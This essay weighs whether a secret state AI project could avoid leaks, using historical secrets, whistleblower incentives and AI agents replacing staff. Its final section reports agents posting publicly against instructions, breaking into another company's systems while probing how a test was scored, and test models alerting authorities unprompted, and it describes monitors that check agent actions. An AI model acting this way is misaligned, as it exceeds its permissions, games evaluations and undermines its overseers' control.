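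Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate *p* from real scandals. He wanted to show that hoaxes such as a faked Moon landing would involve too many people to stay secret, so he used the lowest rate he found, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or about four in a million. His highest estimate was 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, about sixty times as high. The table applies the formula to the three illustrative projects over three years.

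| Yearly chance that one person talks | 200 people | 1,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (invented) | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.000245 (Grimes's highest) | 14% | 52% | 97% |
| 0.00000409 (Grimes's lowest) | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6% |

*N* should include only people who know enough to expose the project, so strict compartmentalisation would bring the 1,000-person project's figures closer to those in the first column.

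Grimes's own formula is slightly different. It uses the chance that at least one insider talks in a given year, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, as the expected number of leaks that year. The two are nearly equal when leaks are rare, so the bottom row of the table hardly changes. But a probability can't be more than one, so his formula never gives more than one expected leak a year, and the chance of exposure within three years can't pass 95%, however large the project. For 1,000 people and a rate of 0.001, it gives an 85% chance.

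### How little anyone knows about the rate

Grimes used three cases. He assumed that each secret had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, then worked backwards from the number of people involved and the number of years it was kept.

| Secret | People | Years | Lowest yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
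| Tuskegee study, which denied penicillin to black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

The result depends heavily on how many people are assumed to have known the secret. Grimes counts the agency's entire staff of 30,000, though he admits that far fewer would have known about the surveillance. If 1,000 had known, his method would give a rate thirty times as high, and the chance that a covert project of 1,000 people leaks within three years would rise from 1.2% to 31%. Edward Snowden, who revealed the surveillance in 2013, worked for a contractor, so the staff count may not include him.

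The Tuskegee case is even weaker evidence, because the doctors published results from the study in medical journals for decades. Its 25 years show how long other people tolerated the study rather than how long its staff kept quiet.

A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the paper's formula was wrong whenever the number of insiders changed over time. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this, and the results for a constant staff stayed the same. Another reader in the same discussion raised a more damaging objection, that nobody could derive a general rate from three examples when one was more than fifty times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. That is fair, but it is a reason to try several rates, whereas Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy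 theories*, used the lowest one again.

All three cases are also secrets that came out. If nine others of the same size and age stayed hidden for each one exposed, the true rate would be roughly a tenth of what the exposed cases suggest. Grimes accepts that there may be such a bias but thinks his generous headcounts more than offset it. He may be right about the surveillance case, where the headcount could easily be thirty times too high. Nobody can check whether the headcounts offset the bias, because some of the secrets that never leaked are still unknown.

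Insiders who react to the same event may also leak together. Suppose that people leak as often as the invented rate implies, but always in groups of ten. In a project of 1,000 people, the expected number of separate leaks over three years falls from three to 0.3, and the chance of at least one falls from 95% to 26%. The project would probably stay secret for longer, but when a leak came, ten people would confirm one another's stories.

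The rate would also change over time. Alibek's risk of defecting was presumably close to zero in 1975 and very high by the end of 1991, so an average over his whole career would be wrong for both years. For a covert AI project, the risk might be highest when a model first did something alarming, or when staff learned that the rival they feared had kept its promises.

### Leaks that people ignored or disbelieved

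The formula assumes that every leak ends the secret, but some leaks change nothing. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about the FBI's forensic failures between 1992 and 1997. They ignored him, Grimes notes, and it took him years to expose the failures.

The Manhattan Project leaked to the public once, in March 1944, when the *Cleveland Press* printed an article about a forbidden town in New Mexico, run by Oppenheimer, where people heard tremendous explosions. The reporter had apparently picked up the story on holiday and didn't know what the scientists were making. Wartime censors asked other papers not to repeat the story, and it was soon forgotten.

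Evidence about Soviet biological weapons also met with disbelief. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Reports reached the West within a year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and several respected Western scientists found this plausible. Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

Governments can also believe only the parts of a defector's account that suit them. Kamel told the inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons on his orders. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British leaders cited his defection as proof of how much Iraq had hidden, but said little about this claim. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found that the claim was largely true.

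AI may make informants harder to assess. Mulligan warns that a fraud can now use a language model to invent a convincing employer, colleagues and documents, which would make it harder to tell a genuine engineer from a hidden data centre apart from a liar. He also thinks many intelligence officers know too little about AI to recognise valuable information, though he believes basic training would fix this.

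### Large secrets that lasted

Biopreparat is the strongest evidence that a big staff can keep a secret. It employed tens of thousands of people, including 9,000 scientists and engineers, according to Issues in Science and Technology. At the invented rate of one leak per 1,000 people a year, those 9,000 would have produced 135 leaks over 15 years. In that time, one senior insider, Pasechnik, is known to have told a foreign government the programme's true size. The invented rate is therefore much too high for a closed country whose secret police watched the staff.

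Britain was a relatively open society during the war, yet most of the public learned only in 1974 that it had broken German codes at Bletchley Park, where about 9,000 people worked. But one of the staff, John Cairncross, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union during the war.

Los Alamos staff kept their work secret from their neighbours and most of their relatives, but at least four of them spied for Moscow: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified only in 2019. Stalin knew about the bomb project years before Harry Truman, who had his first full briefing in April 1945, after he became president. Spies want only their own side to learn the secret, so the absence of public leaks is poor evidence that other governments don't know. A state breaking an AI agreement would worry much more about those governments finding out than about newspapers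 doing so.

The rough leak rates below divide the known leaks in these histories by the number of people and years. The Dimona rate uses Vanunu's account that about 150 people were allowed into the underground plant where he worked, which had run for around twenty years.

| Secret | People × years | Known leaks | Yearly rate | Chance for 1,000 people over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, to Soviet intelligence | 5,000 × 2.3 | 4 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 65% |
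| Dimona's underground plant, to the press | 150 × 20 | 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 63% |
| Biopreparat's scientists and engineers, to the West | 9,000 × 15 | 1 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% |

The Los Alamos rate is probably too low, because the figure of 5,000 people includes families and the laboratory started with far fewer. The Biopreparat rate is also too low if most of its scientists never learned enough to expose the program. If only 1,500 of them did, the rate would be six times as high and the last figure would be about 12%. Two of the rates are each based on a single person, and intelligence services may know of other informants they have never named.

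The gap between the top and bottom rows is still too large to be explained by counting errors alone. Soviet biologists could seldom meet foreigners, whereas Hall could walk into an office in New York. A covert AI project in a country with open borders would probably have a leak rate closer to that of Los Alamos, and more likely than not at least one of 1,000 knowledgeable staff would talk within three years. A state that could watch its people as closely as the Soviet Union did might keep secrets considerably better, provided it could still recruit good researchers under that surveillance.

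## Detecting a secret project through its people

Outsiders can look for a secret AI project by watching what known researchers do in public, or by getting someone inside it to talk. Public traces mostly help investigators decide where to look, while insiders can supply proof. Insiders seem to have given the first clear evidence in three or four of eight well-known cases of hidden nuclear work.

### Flerov and the missing papers

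In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. By early 1942 Flerov was in the air force, and he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. He was right, and American physicists had begun to withhold papers on fission in 1940, mainly to keep them from Germany.

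That April Flerov wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research. He couldn't tell from the missing papers where the Americans were working or how far they had got. His letter may have had little effect, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen it.

Moscow already had better evidence from a spy, who in October 1941 had passed on a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. But Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap, and nobody acted on the report, Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*. Stalin approved a small project only in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. Flerov's inference and the stolen report were each easy to dismiss alone, but together they would have been much more convincing, because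 Flerov had reached his conclusion without seeing any intelligence.

### Researchers who drop out of sight

Flerov could notice the silence because a whole subject had vanished from the journals. The leading American AI companies publish little, so a missing paper there is almost no evidence of a secret project. It is stronger evidence at Chinese developers that still credit their staff by name.

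An analyst today would therefore look at individual researchers as well as research topics. Someone might stop publishing, leave a job without naming a new one, or move to a town where several former colleagues have recently gone. Each sign alone is weak evidence, but ten people who show all three would be worth investigating.

Tracking key personnel requires a list of names, regular updates, and analysts who know the field and read the relevant languages. There are partial precedents. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has built a database of the people, institutions and research in Chinese AI, along with a prototype "watchboard" for anticipating developments. The project was a pilot for following Chinese technology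 in general, so it did not test whether such a system could find hidden staff.

The arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose a verification body follows 5,000 researchers, and 4% of them go quiet each year for ordinary reasons. That makes 200 people. If a covert project hires 20 of the 5,000 and half of those go quiet, the total rises to 210, which nobody would notice. Location helps a lot. If the 200 live in 50 cities at random, each city has four on average, and ten recruits in one place would bring it to about 14. Chance alone would produce a group that large somewhere in only about 0.4% of years. (All these figures are invented.)

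But researchers don't change jobs at random, and an unannounced start-up produces the same pattern as a covert project. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024. Her company, Thinking Machines Lab, introduced itself in February 2025 with about thirty staff, many of them from OpenAI. For several months, a tracking system would have shown some of the field's best-known people leaving good jobs for no stated employer. Journalists had reported, though, that Murati was raising money. A start-up usually has investors and a lease, and usually wants to be noticed eventually, so a few polite questions would clear up most such cases.

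An agreement that banned frontier research would mean fewer start-ups of this kind, and so fewer false alarms from them. But in its first months, thousands of researchers would lose their jobs or change fields at once. This would make a tracking system close to useless just when a cheating state was most likely to be recruiting. Analysts would need a good picture of the field from before the ban.

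Tracking researchers would probably expose a project that hired famous people one by one. It would probably miss one that quietly borrowed a team from a large company, because the team's members could keep publishing old work.

### How hidden nuclear programmes came to light

Nuclear programmes provide the longest record of governments trying to find secret technical work. The table lists what seems to have given outsiders their first clear evidence in eight well-known cases. The classification is rough because intelligence agencies protect their sources and often had weaker hints earlier.

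| Hidden work | First clear evidence | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Dimona reactor, 1958–60 | American spy-plane photographs, later supported by reports from visitors | Aerial photographs |
| South Africa's test site, 1977 | Soviet satellite photographs | Satellite |
| Taiwan's weapons research, 1980s | Reports to the CIA from the deputy head of a nuclear institute | Insider |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment, 1991 | An Iraqi engineer who defected after the Gulf War | Insider |
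| North Korea's plutonium, 1992 | Samples that contradicted the official declaration | Inspectors |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, 2002 | An announcement by an exiled opposition group | Possibly insiders |
| Libya's enrichment programme, by 2003 | Informants in the smuggling network that supplied it | Insider at a supplier |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Photographs that Israeli agents took from an official's computer | Stolen files |

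Insiders were the first source in three cases, or four if the Iranian exiles got their information from people who worked on the project. Some analysts suspect a foreign intelligence service gave it to them instead. Inspectors were the first source in only one case, although they later did much of the work to prove what had happened.

Iraq shows how a defector's account can guide inspections. Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the country's declared nuclear sites but missed a large secret programme, some of it at a site they were inspecting. An engineer who defected described calutrons like the ones at Oak Ridge, and without that account inspectors would have had much less idea what to look for. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying the calutrons away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

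This record includes only programmes that somebody found, so it can't show what share of secret programmes stays hidden. The evidence can also arrive late. By the time it did, Iraq had worked on enrichment for most of a decade and Syria's reactor was nearly complete. A covert AI project might need only two or three years.

Insiders should matter even more for AI. Enrichment plants shed tiny particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth. Scher points out that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective of the 28 verification methods he lists against covert projects. Mulligan also argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes disinformation widespread and easy to produce, though he warns that counter-intelligence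 services could use AI to predict where officers will meet those sources.

### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Scher wants secure channels for reporting a secret project, including anonymous ones, with money for the informant and asylum for the informant's family. He models the payments on those of the American Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since the programme began in 2010. In 2023 one person received almost $279 million.

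The SEC can afford this because the money comes from penalties that companies pay. A government caught running a secret AI project probably wouldn't pay a fine, so other governments would have to put up the money in advance. That seems affordable, since a fund of $1 billion would pay for ten awards of $100 million and equal about 0.35% of private investment in American AI in 2025.

Money addresses only some of what deters whistleblowers. In the cases that Beri and Baker (2026) analysed, they often had to overcome fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on their report. Their fears were reasonable, since between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation and between 43% and 57% damaged their career prospects. They also tended to turn to more independent, outside recipients over time. On a covert project, complaining to a manager first would be dangerous, because the person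 could lose the chance to complain again.

Only 13% of these whistleblowers were anonymous. In AI, however, AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* reports that anonymous reporting has become far more common than reporting by name. AIWI, which supports insiders at AI companies, tracked 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about safety. The two collections cover different industries and periods, and neither is a random sample. Anonymity would also protect people less on a covert project, because if only 200 people know the secret, a report with convincing technical detail may narrow the suspects to five.

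Ordinary employment law would help even less. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June 2025 AI employees in the United States had no dedicated protection and had to rely on patchy state laws. California has since protected some staff who report catastrophic risks. But laws like these restrain private employers, and on a covert project the state that would have to enforce them is also the one that ordered the work.

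Asylum is a better answer to that, if people can reach it. China already requires some AI executives' spouses and children to get permission before travelling, so an informant there might have to choose between staying silent and leaving relatives behind. A verification body could accept reports from people still inside the country and promise them asylum later, but it couldn't protect them in the meantime.

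Rewards and asylum also attract liars. An Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, arrived in Germany in 1999 seeking asylum and told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. The American government used his story to justify invading Iraq. No such laboratories turned up, and in 2011 he admitted he had invented them. Paying only after investigators confirm a report would discourage some frauds, but it would also make honest informants wait, perhaps for years.

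### Interviews with scientists

Interviews need little technology, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at a site with representatives of the inspected country present. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might similarly oversee interviews about AI, to prevent misconduct. That would protect researchers from foreign inspectors, but anyone on a covert project would have to answer in front of the government that was hiding it.

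The United Nations tried to solve this problem in Iraq. A Security Council resolution of November 2002 allowed inspectors to question scientists without Iraqi officials present, and to take the scientists and their families abroad for questioning. Hans Blix, who led the chemical, biological and missile inspectors, reported on 7 March 2003 that they had asked 38 people for private interviews and ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. The invasion began less than two weeks later, before any interviews abroad had taken place.

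Many observers took the refusals as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. It had none of any significance, so most of the scientists who refused were presumably afraid of their own government, or of seeming disloyal. A researcher's refusal to talk about AI work would be similarly hard to interpret.

Interviews may be more useful when inspectors compare them. If twenty engineers from the same department are honest, their accounts of what they did last year should roughly agree, with small differences in what they remember. A government could coach the engineers, but it would then be telling all twenty that there was something to hide.

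### Lie detection

A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more valuable. Scher would use one on both researchers and officials likely to know about covert projects. But the polygraph isn't reliable enough. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

Scher argues that even a weak signal could justify further investigation. Take an official whom inspectors think has a 5% chance of knowing about a secret project. With the error rates from the National Research Council's example, a test catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 16% of honest people. If the official fails, the probability rises to

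0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.16) ≈ 21%

and if the official passes, it falls to about 1%. A failed test would justify checking the official's travel and meetings, but the official would still probably be honest. Trained liars would do better than this calculation assumes, and compartmentalisation would let a government send officials who truthfully know nothing.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has greater hopes for lie detectors. Its *Plan A* lists them among its "silver bullets" for verification and suggests further research on them. The group wants people to develop them openly so that no single government or company controls them. A government with its own working lie detector could also use it to screen out recruits who might later report a covert project.

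### Hiring and pay

Intelligence services can also look for the recruiting itself. Scher mentions using financial records to spot AI chip rentals or hiring, and talking to researchers and people close to them. An unexplained bonus would be useful evidence, and so would several researchers describing similar vague job offers. Candidates who turned the project down might be the best source, because they know it exists and have no further stake in it.

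Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I in 1972 to New START, explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other by "national technical means" and banned interference with that monitoring. In practice, these means were satellites and similar equipment. An AI agreement could protect technical monitoring in the same way, but few governments would let foreign officers question their engineers in secret.

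High pay is a poor clue by itself because it looks normal at any AI company, including one used as a cover. Financial intelligence would probably be most useful after other evidence, such as a cluster of vanished researchers, had pointed to a particular employer.

Scher's last suggestion is the sting operation, in which investigators pose as recruiters for an illegal project and see who accepts. Police already run stings in drug and terrorism cases. Even a few well-publicised stings might make candidates suspicious of genuine covert offers. But stings could also entrap people who would never have looked for such work, and would do little against a government that could order its researchers to take part.

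### What tracking would cost researchers

Most people on a tracking list would have done nothing wrong. Scher warns that governments could misuse several of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblowing much safer, because it doesn't require monitoring everyone.

Suspicion of scientists has gone wrong in the United States before. In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative to counter economic espionage. In January 2021 it charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over allegedly undisclosed links to China, and it dropped the case a year later. The department ended the initiative in 2022 after critics complained that it had created a perception of bias. People monitoring AI researchers would also be tempted to treat links to China as suspicious, because so many of the researchers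 were born there.

A government could also use a list of the most important researchers to decide whose passport to take away, or whom to recruit for a secret project of its own. These risks are a good reason to start with public information, keep the list small, and require a judge's permission before anyone reads private messages. These limits would make tracking less effective, but probably not by much, because the clues that analysts can most easily compare across thousands of people are public.

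### A less than 10% chance of success?

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, contains the most detailed public attempt to judge a covert project's chances of success. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to monitor nearly all AI chips, develop AI slowly under shared rules, and delay superintelligence until 2040. In one branch of the scenario, China tries to build advanced AI in secret.

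To win, such a project would have to stay undetected and progress fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% and concludes that the project wouldn't be worth attempting. This estimate applies only to this scenario, which assumes competent American enforcement.

It depends mainly on chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, gives the central assumptions that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox say the plan assumes that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. A commenter quotes the supplement on covert projects as estimating that a Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and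 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting compute tenfold would make AI's self-improvement six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with 1.5% of the compute would go about 26 times slower. Progress that took six months with all the compute would then take 13 years, or from 5 to 22 years across the interval. Five years might well be short enough to tempt a government.

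A reader of the project's blog objected that China might gain from cheating even if it never won, because the agreement would slow America in the meantime. This is a fair criticism of the conclusion that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile, but it doesn't affect the estimate itself. Other commenters worry that someone will discover an algorithm efficient enough to make a small hidden stock of chips dangerous. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress for this reason. One commenter added that if only Washington and Beijing knew of such an algorithm, both governments could run it secretly.

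The estimate also assumes that the diversion starts only a year early, but a state that saw an agreement coming could start sooner. The project's team had different intuitions about covert projects and reports "substantial uncertainty", so it is safer to treat the figure as a considered guess.

If the hidden project needed more than a decade, its people would be much more likely to expose it. At the leak rate calculated earlier for Los Alamos, 1,000 insiders would have about a 97% chance of at least one leak in ten years, compared with only about 7% at Biopreparat's rate. At the Los Alamos rate, the chance would be 50% for a team of 200 and about 7% for a team of 20. Small teams would also leave fewer gaps in the public record for analysts to find, but no team of 20 is known to have built a frontier model.

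## Replacing human staff with AI agents

A covert project would need far fewer people if AI agents could do much of the work. By late 2026, agents wrote most of the code at Anthropic and handled many routine research tasks there and at OpenAI, while people still chose what to study and judged the results. With agents like these, a state could perhaps halve the staff of the illustrative 1,000-person project. Cutting the staff to 100 would require better agents, and another organization would have to supply the guards.

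### How much of the research agents do

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But writing code is only part of an engineer's job. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of this code has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law: when one step of a process speeds up, the remaining steps limit the gain. If an engineer spends half the day writing code and an agent takes over all of it, the engineer can get at most twice as much done.

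Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a broader measure, based on Slack messages and other internal records, that Anthropic published in September. It rates research and engineering work from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). At level 4 Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that 26% of the work had reached this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least level 3, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached level 5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

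OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, whereas before June they had worked fewer hours than people. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents can replace.

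The agents also needed a lot of help. People intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. People still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to deploy a system.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar division of labour at Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and use AI models largely as research assistants. METR also saw some signs that AI working entirely on its own would soon contribute more.

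### Whether research has become faster

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that its pace had less than doubled. METR, which saw the unredacted figures, was less sure. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

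According to The Indian Express, METR also found in its 11-week study that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

Five days after METR published this, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself and did not seem close to able to replace all the company's research staff.

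Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the redactions on the grounds that the details could help others go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

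That may change soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that improve themselves without human help less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

### From 1,000 people to 500 or 100

The most optimistic estimate of how many people agents could replace comes from the staff who use them. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. If this were true, 38 researchers and engineers could do the work of 450. But Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. People probably count tasks they wouldn't have done by hand, and the slower steps still limit overall progress.

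The change in pace gives a more cautious estimate. AI multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.45 if it caused just over half of the extra speed, and by 1.9 if it caused all of it. How many people this could replace depends on how progress grows with staff. If twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, a project could maintain the old pace with 240 to 310 researchers and engineers instead of 450. If progress grows only with the square root of their number, because people duplicate one another's work and wait for the same chips, 125 to 215 would be enough. Both ranges assume that the project can run as many agents per researcher as Anthropic does.

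Halving the whole staff would require the lowest of these figures. The table shows how a project might shrink to 500 or 100 people. The division of staff between jobs is an assumption, and the leak rates are those estimated earlier from Los Alamos and Biopreparat.

| | Without agents | Staff halved | Staff cut by nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 450 | 125 | 25 |
| Annotators, subject experts and testers | 150 | 30 | 5 |
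| Operators of chips and buildings | 120 | 110 | 25 |
| Guards, vetting and counter-intelligence | 150 | 140 | 35 |
| Administration and support | 130 | 95 | 10 |
| Researchers approached, if one in three accepts | 1,350 | 375 | 75 |
| Researchers who refuse | 900 | 250 | 50 |
| Chance of a leak in three years, Los Alamos rate | 65% | 41% | 10% |
| Chance of a leak in three years, Biopreparat rate | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

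Agents can't serve as armed guards or replace broken chips. Even if they took over every research, testing and office job, the original project would still have 270 guards, vetting officers and operators. A staff of 100 is therefore possible only on a much smaller site, or on a military base whose own staff do most of the guarding and maintenance. The table doesn't count the base's staff, although they could still tell someone that the base has a building they may not enter.

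The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks it is on this path, but that is a forecast by a company that sells AI agents.

The leak figures are calculated as if everyone on the staff could expose the project. In the original version, only around 200 of the 1,000 staff would know the project's purpose. Agents would reduce that number by a smaller proportion than they reduce the staff, because a researcher who supervises agents working on data, code and tests sees more of the project than one who does a single job. If 140 people in the project of 500 know its purpose, the chance that at least one of them reveals it within three years is 14% at the Los Alamos rate, compared with 19% for 200 people.

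Agents could also make some secrets easier to divide among staff. An agent could diagnose a failed training run without any one person seeing all the data, code and hardware records. OpenAI's experience suggests that agents are already good at related work. Several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

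### The people who are hardest to replace

AI agents currently replace the staff a covert project could recruit most easily. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. Interns and recent graduates are plentiful, and few people outside their universities would notice if they disappeared from public view. The project would still need people who can decide which idea deserves an expensive training run, recognise a misleading result, and judge whether a model is safe to use. David Luan would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for such a run, so recruiting 25 of them would mean hiring about a sixth of the group.

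A state could afford to treat such a small group very well. Paying 25 people an extra $10 million each would cost $250 million a year. The state could also spend months vetting each of them and find good jobs for their spouses. But each person would be harder to replace, and would know it. When one of 450 researchers resigns, colleagues can usually take over the work, but a team of 25 may lose the only person who understands part of the project. A project without junior staff would also have nobody in training to replace those who leave.

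Replacing staff with AI agents would also leave fewer people who might object. A secret project with hundreds of researchers has to persuade all of them that the work is justified, or at least keep them from sharing their doubts with each other. If the project needed only 25 researchers, recruiters could look for people who already believed the work was justified.

### The model and the chips

A project that depends on agents needs a model good enough to do the research and enough chips to run it. Scher argues that most AI research today takes both human experts and compute, but will take only compute once models are capable enough. He also notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

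Renting agents from an AI company would be risky, because the company could see what they were working on. The project would need the model's weights so it could run the model on its own chips. It might use published weights, or get them from a domestic company that cooperated with the government. Scher also doubts that corporate security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing them. A state without its own leading developer would probably have to use older models, because the models with which Anthropic's staff reported twelvefold gains are unreleased.

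An agreement could try to stop anyone from building models that can do AI research. Scher suggests, for example, that it might cap code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on research tests. He admits that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. The restriction would also come too late for models that states had already copied.

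Chips would be a tighter constraint than money. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of computing a day at the company's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per researcher. A rich state could pay either sum, but it would also have to hide the chips, and chips running agents can't be used for experiments or training. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. When it restricted work on its Astra model in August, use of its other models rose enough within a week to offset about 85% of the decline.

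A project that replaces staff with AI agents has fewer insiders to worry about but more hardware to hide. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, especially if models become good at research before an agreement is in place.

### Would agents keep the secret?

An AI agent has no former colleagues to confide in and would gain nothing from foreign citizenship. Its operators can also record everything it does, and Scher points out that intensive monitoring raises fewer legal and ethical objections for AI systems than for people.

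But agents don't always follow their instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had posted publicly on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, against its instructions. That month, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so they weren't trying to expose anyone. A similar attack by a covert project's agents could still lead investigators to the project.

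Agents might also report a project deliberately. In 2025 Anthropic tested its models in artificial workplace scenarios, and some tried to alert the authorities or the press when they came across what looked like serious wrongdoing. The most drastic behaviour occurred when the instructions encouraged the model to take the initiative. A government secretly breaking an agreement on dangerous AI could plausibly count as serious wrongdoing. Managers could give agents the cover story they gave human recruits, but agents that handle the code and training records would have plenty of evidence against it.

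The state could try to train such behaviour out of a model, then test the model thousands of times in made-up situations, which it couldn't do with a human recruit. But it couldn't fully trust the results, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

The leak formula works badly for agents because it assumes that insiders act independently. A thousand copies of one model are more like a single insider with a thousand opportunities to talk. If the model tends to report a certain kind of evidence, any copy that sees such evidence may report it, but otherwise adding copies may hardly increase the risk.

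Anthropic's precautions show how much supervision agents can require. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. Raj reports that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions made that month. Many of these were probably harmless mistakes or false alarms, and Anthropic has not said how many involved confidential information. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people looked at around 50 of them. Zinner notes that Anthropic also plans, under its safety policy, to watch for insider threats from "humans as well as AI systems themselves". A covert project would need trusted people to run similar monitors, and those people would see some of its most sensitive work.

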